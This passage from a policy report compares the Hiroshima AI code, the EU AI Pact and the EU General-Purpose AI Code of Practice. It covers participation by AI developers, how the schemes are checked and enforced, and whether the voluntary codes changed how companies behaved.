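The Hiroshima code had come out without signatories or monitoring. At a TTC ministerial meeting in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, the EU and the United States issued a joint statement, published by the US trade office (USTR), encouraging advanced AI developers "to further the application" of the code. This went further than the Luleå statement, but the ministers set no deadline and named no companies.

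Monitoring took longer. G7 ministers promised it in March 2024 and turned to the OECD, which ran a pilot that summer and launched a reporting framework in February 2025, according to Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, the most detailed study of the first round. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.)

To take part, an organisation fills in a questionnaire, which in the first version had 39 open-ended questions on topics from risk assessment to content authentication. It must answer all of them and attest that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that no answers are missing and that the links work, but not whether the answers are true. The OECD publishes the report in full, and the organisation is supposed to file a new one at least every 12 months, according to the OECD's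 *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

The only sanction is removal from the OECD's list of participants. The OECD can remove an organisation that stops reporting, gives inaccurate information or acts against what it reported. Since OECD staff do not verify the substance of reports, they would mostly depend on a journalist, researcher or employee to notice the last two.

The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all reported in spring 2025, and Amazon followed in October. A Korean preparatory school and three firms with fewer than ten employees also reported, because the framework is open to almost anyone who develops or uses advanced AI. Meta, xAI, Mistral and Inflection did not report, although Inflection had welcomed the code on the day it came out.

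In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version of the framework, with different questions for model developers, application developers and companies that only deploy AI. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it. By 30 November, the OECD's list of published reports for the new round had 35 entries, but only about 20 of the organisations that had pledged were on it. Amazon and Mistral were among those missing. Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, 16 reported again in the new round.

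The OECD published the first reports of the new round on 2 October 2026, two months after most of the AI Act began to apply. So the public got only one earlier round of reports in the 33 months between the code's release and the Act's general application.

### What the reports contained

Bogen and colleagues read 24 of the first-round reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Anyone comparing how thoroughly two developers tested their models would often have had to compare a general policy with an account of a specific system.

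The answers also lacked detail, partly because many of the questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer without explaining how. On privacy, for example, companies tended to report having policies but said little about how they kept personal information in training data from leaking. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely included error rates or benchmark results.

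More seriously, most organisations did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do, so readers could learn little about how well the public was protected. Some of the large model developers, which had the most resources to answer well, were vague about how their policies worked in practice and relied on documents they had already published.

The two measures Vestager had suggested after Luleå, watermarking and external audits, also made little progress. Larger firms were piloting watermarking and similar tools, but adoption remained limited, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the first 20 reports. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues were still recommending that reports state whether anyone had independently audited any part of them.

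The OECD was more positive about the exercise as a whole. Several participants told it that writing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. This is plausible, but it is the companies' own account. Participants also strongly objected to any ranking of the reports because it could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. That is a fair worry about a voluntary scheme, but if outsiders can't tell good practice from bad, a careful company gains little from reporting.

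### The AI Pact

Breton's AI Pact, the Commission's rival to Vestager's code in 2023, took 16 months to get its first signatures. The European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) announced them on 25 September 2024, and Agence Europe's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories* gives the exact number of companies as 115. The AI Act had already entered into force by then, but none of its prohibitions or duties applied yet.

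Every signatory pledges to adopt a strategy for governing its use of AI and working towards compliance with the Act, to identify which of its systems are likely to count as high-risk, and to promote AI literacy among its staff. More than half have added pledges on matters such as human oversight or labelling deepfakes. The European Commission listed more than 230 signatories by July 2026, including Porsche, IKEA, Mastercard, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI.

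These steps are sensible preparation for a law, but they offer little protection before it applies. A company can keep the second pledge by listing its high-risk systems without changing any of them. The pledges are not legally binding, and the actions in them can be "planned or underway". The Commission invited signatories to report their progress at an event in December 2025. Its account of the results consists of a statement that they "reached multiple milestones" and a video of testimonials.

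When journalists pointed out that Meta, Apple and Mistral had not signed, the Commission replied that the pact was voluntary and useful for planning work that companies would have to do anyway, Eunews (2024) reported. This is a reasonable defence of the pact as preparation, but with it the Commission also conceded that the pact was never meant to replace the law in the meantime. Even as preparation, the pact became somewhat less urgent when the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

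### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also voluntary, but it explains how to meet binding duties. Thirteen independent experts drew it up (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). The EU had planned to release it on 2 May 2025 but published it on 10 July (Jackson, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*, 2025). The duties took effect on 2 August.

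It has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a form on which developers document their models, and the copyright chapter covers the copyright policy the Act requires them to have. The safety and security chapter is only for the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risks".

The safety chapter is more specific than the Hiroshima code about how a company should organise itself. One commitment requires a developer to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The developer must describe this allocation in its safety framework and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Bogen and colleagues had found that the Hiroshima reports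 revealed little about how companies assigned responsibility.

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following it, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if it proved compliance another way. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The incentive to sign was strong, but the accusation is overstated, because Meta refused.

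Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, were among the first to sign the code. Meta argued that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path. TechInformed reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the safety chapter and called the rest "overreach", and that no Chinese company had signed.

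The number of full signatories on the European Commission's list fell from 28 in April 2026 to 21 in September. Eight names disappeared and one was added. All eight were little-known organisations, so the drop hardly affects how much of the industry the code covers.

Companies that did not sign still had to obey the law. They "need to demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Office accepted that signatories might need time to put some measures in place, such as those on cybersecurity, so signing did not mean immediate compliance.

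On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff at that point, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, but the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

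### How the three schemes compare

| | Hiroshima code | AI Pact | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available from | October 2023 (reporting from February 2025) | September 2024 | July 2025 |
| What it asked | Eleven broad actions, and from 2025 a public report | A governance strategy, a list of likely high-risk systems, and staff training | Model documentation, a copyright policy and, for the most advanced models, detailed risk management |
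| Who checked | OECD staff, for completeness only | Nobody; companies reported on themselves | The AI Office, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| What happened to those who did nothing | Nothing | Nothing | They had to prove compliance with the Act in another way |

Participation by leading developers was uneven. The table below uses the OECD's list of 30 November 2026, the Commission's July list for the AI Pact and its September list for the Code of Practice.

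| Developer | Hiroshima report, 2025 | Hiroshima report, 2026 | AI Pact | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Apparently (the entry has no name) | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | No | Safety chapter only |

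Mistral and xAI did not join any scheme until one carried legal consequences. Similarly, another voluntary EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, had more than 180 signatories two days before the labelling duties took effect in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). This fits the idea that an approaching law prompts companies to sign, although signing is also less of a burden when a company will have to do the work anyway.

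Meta's case shows the limits of a purely voluntary stopgap. Until August 2025, Meta could stay out of every voluntary scheme and still have no duties under the Act as a model developer. After that date, it could still refuse to sign the Code of Practice, but it had to comply with the Act.

### Did the codes change what companies did?

The best argument for voluntary codes is that they prepare companies and governments for law. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, compared the Hiroshima code with the laws, bills and guidelines of G7 members and found them highly interoperable, meaning that a company could follow both the code and the national rules without much conflict. They argue that such a code can influence companies that expect regulation, serve as a reference in private contracts and affect how courts decide liability.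 Governments can also copy its content into their own rules, as Japan had already done by putting the Hiroshima principles for advanced AI into its AI Guidelines for Business.

This evidence only compares texts, though, and they match partly because the G7 built the code on policies its members already had. The Japanese guidelines are also voluntary. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe using the Hiroshima code in the EU AI Act's codes of practice as an opportunity, not something that had happened. They also concede that the code's "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility".

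Some evidence supports the opposing argument that companies mostly promise what they already do. Most of the companies that made the White House commitments were already doing third-party testing, and several developers filled their Hiroshima reports with links to existing documents. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026, as enforcement approached, OpenAI outlined how its safety work matched the Code of Practice. A company could publish such an account whether or not it had changed its practices.

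Vague promises make it hard to tell whether voluntary commitments filled the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve leading developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks, part of another voluntary effort that followed a 2024 summit in Seoul. Outsiders often could not determine from the wording whether a company had kept its commitments. A developer that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median, so most companies fell well short of practices already in use at other companies.

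None of these studies compares what companies did before and after they joined a scheme, or compares members with similar companies that stayed out. Nor does any of them identify a dangerous model that a company held back, a test it added or a flaw it fixed because of the Hiroshima code or the AI Pact. Such cases may exist. Companies reported better internal coordination, which is some sign of change, but their own reports are weak evidence that the public was safer.

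*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of how 200 of the world's largest companies discuss AI risks, draws a comparison with climate reporting. Companies first reported their emissions voluntarily and inconsistently. A common framework followed, and regulators then built mandatory standards on it, much as supporters of the Hiroshima code would hope. But the change in behaviour the study cites came with the mandate. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers.

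By that standard, AI reporting is at an early stage. Saeri and colleagues describe the Hiroshima framework as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". In documents they collected in early 2026, 32 of the 100 largest companies publicly acknowledged no AI risk. Among the developers of general-purpose AI in their sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample leaves out several leading developers that are not publicly listed, and a company may manage a risk without mentioning it. Still, more than two years of voluntary codes had not made it normal for large companies to discuss these risks in public.
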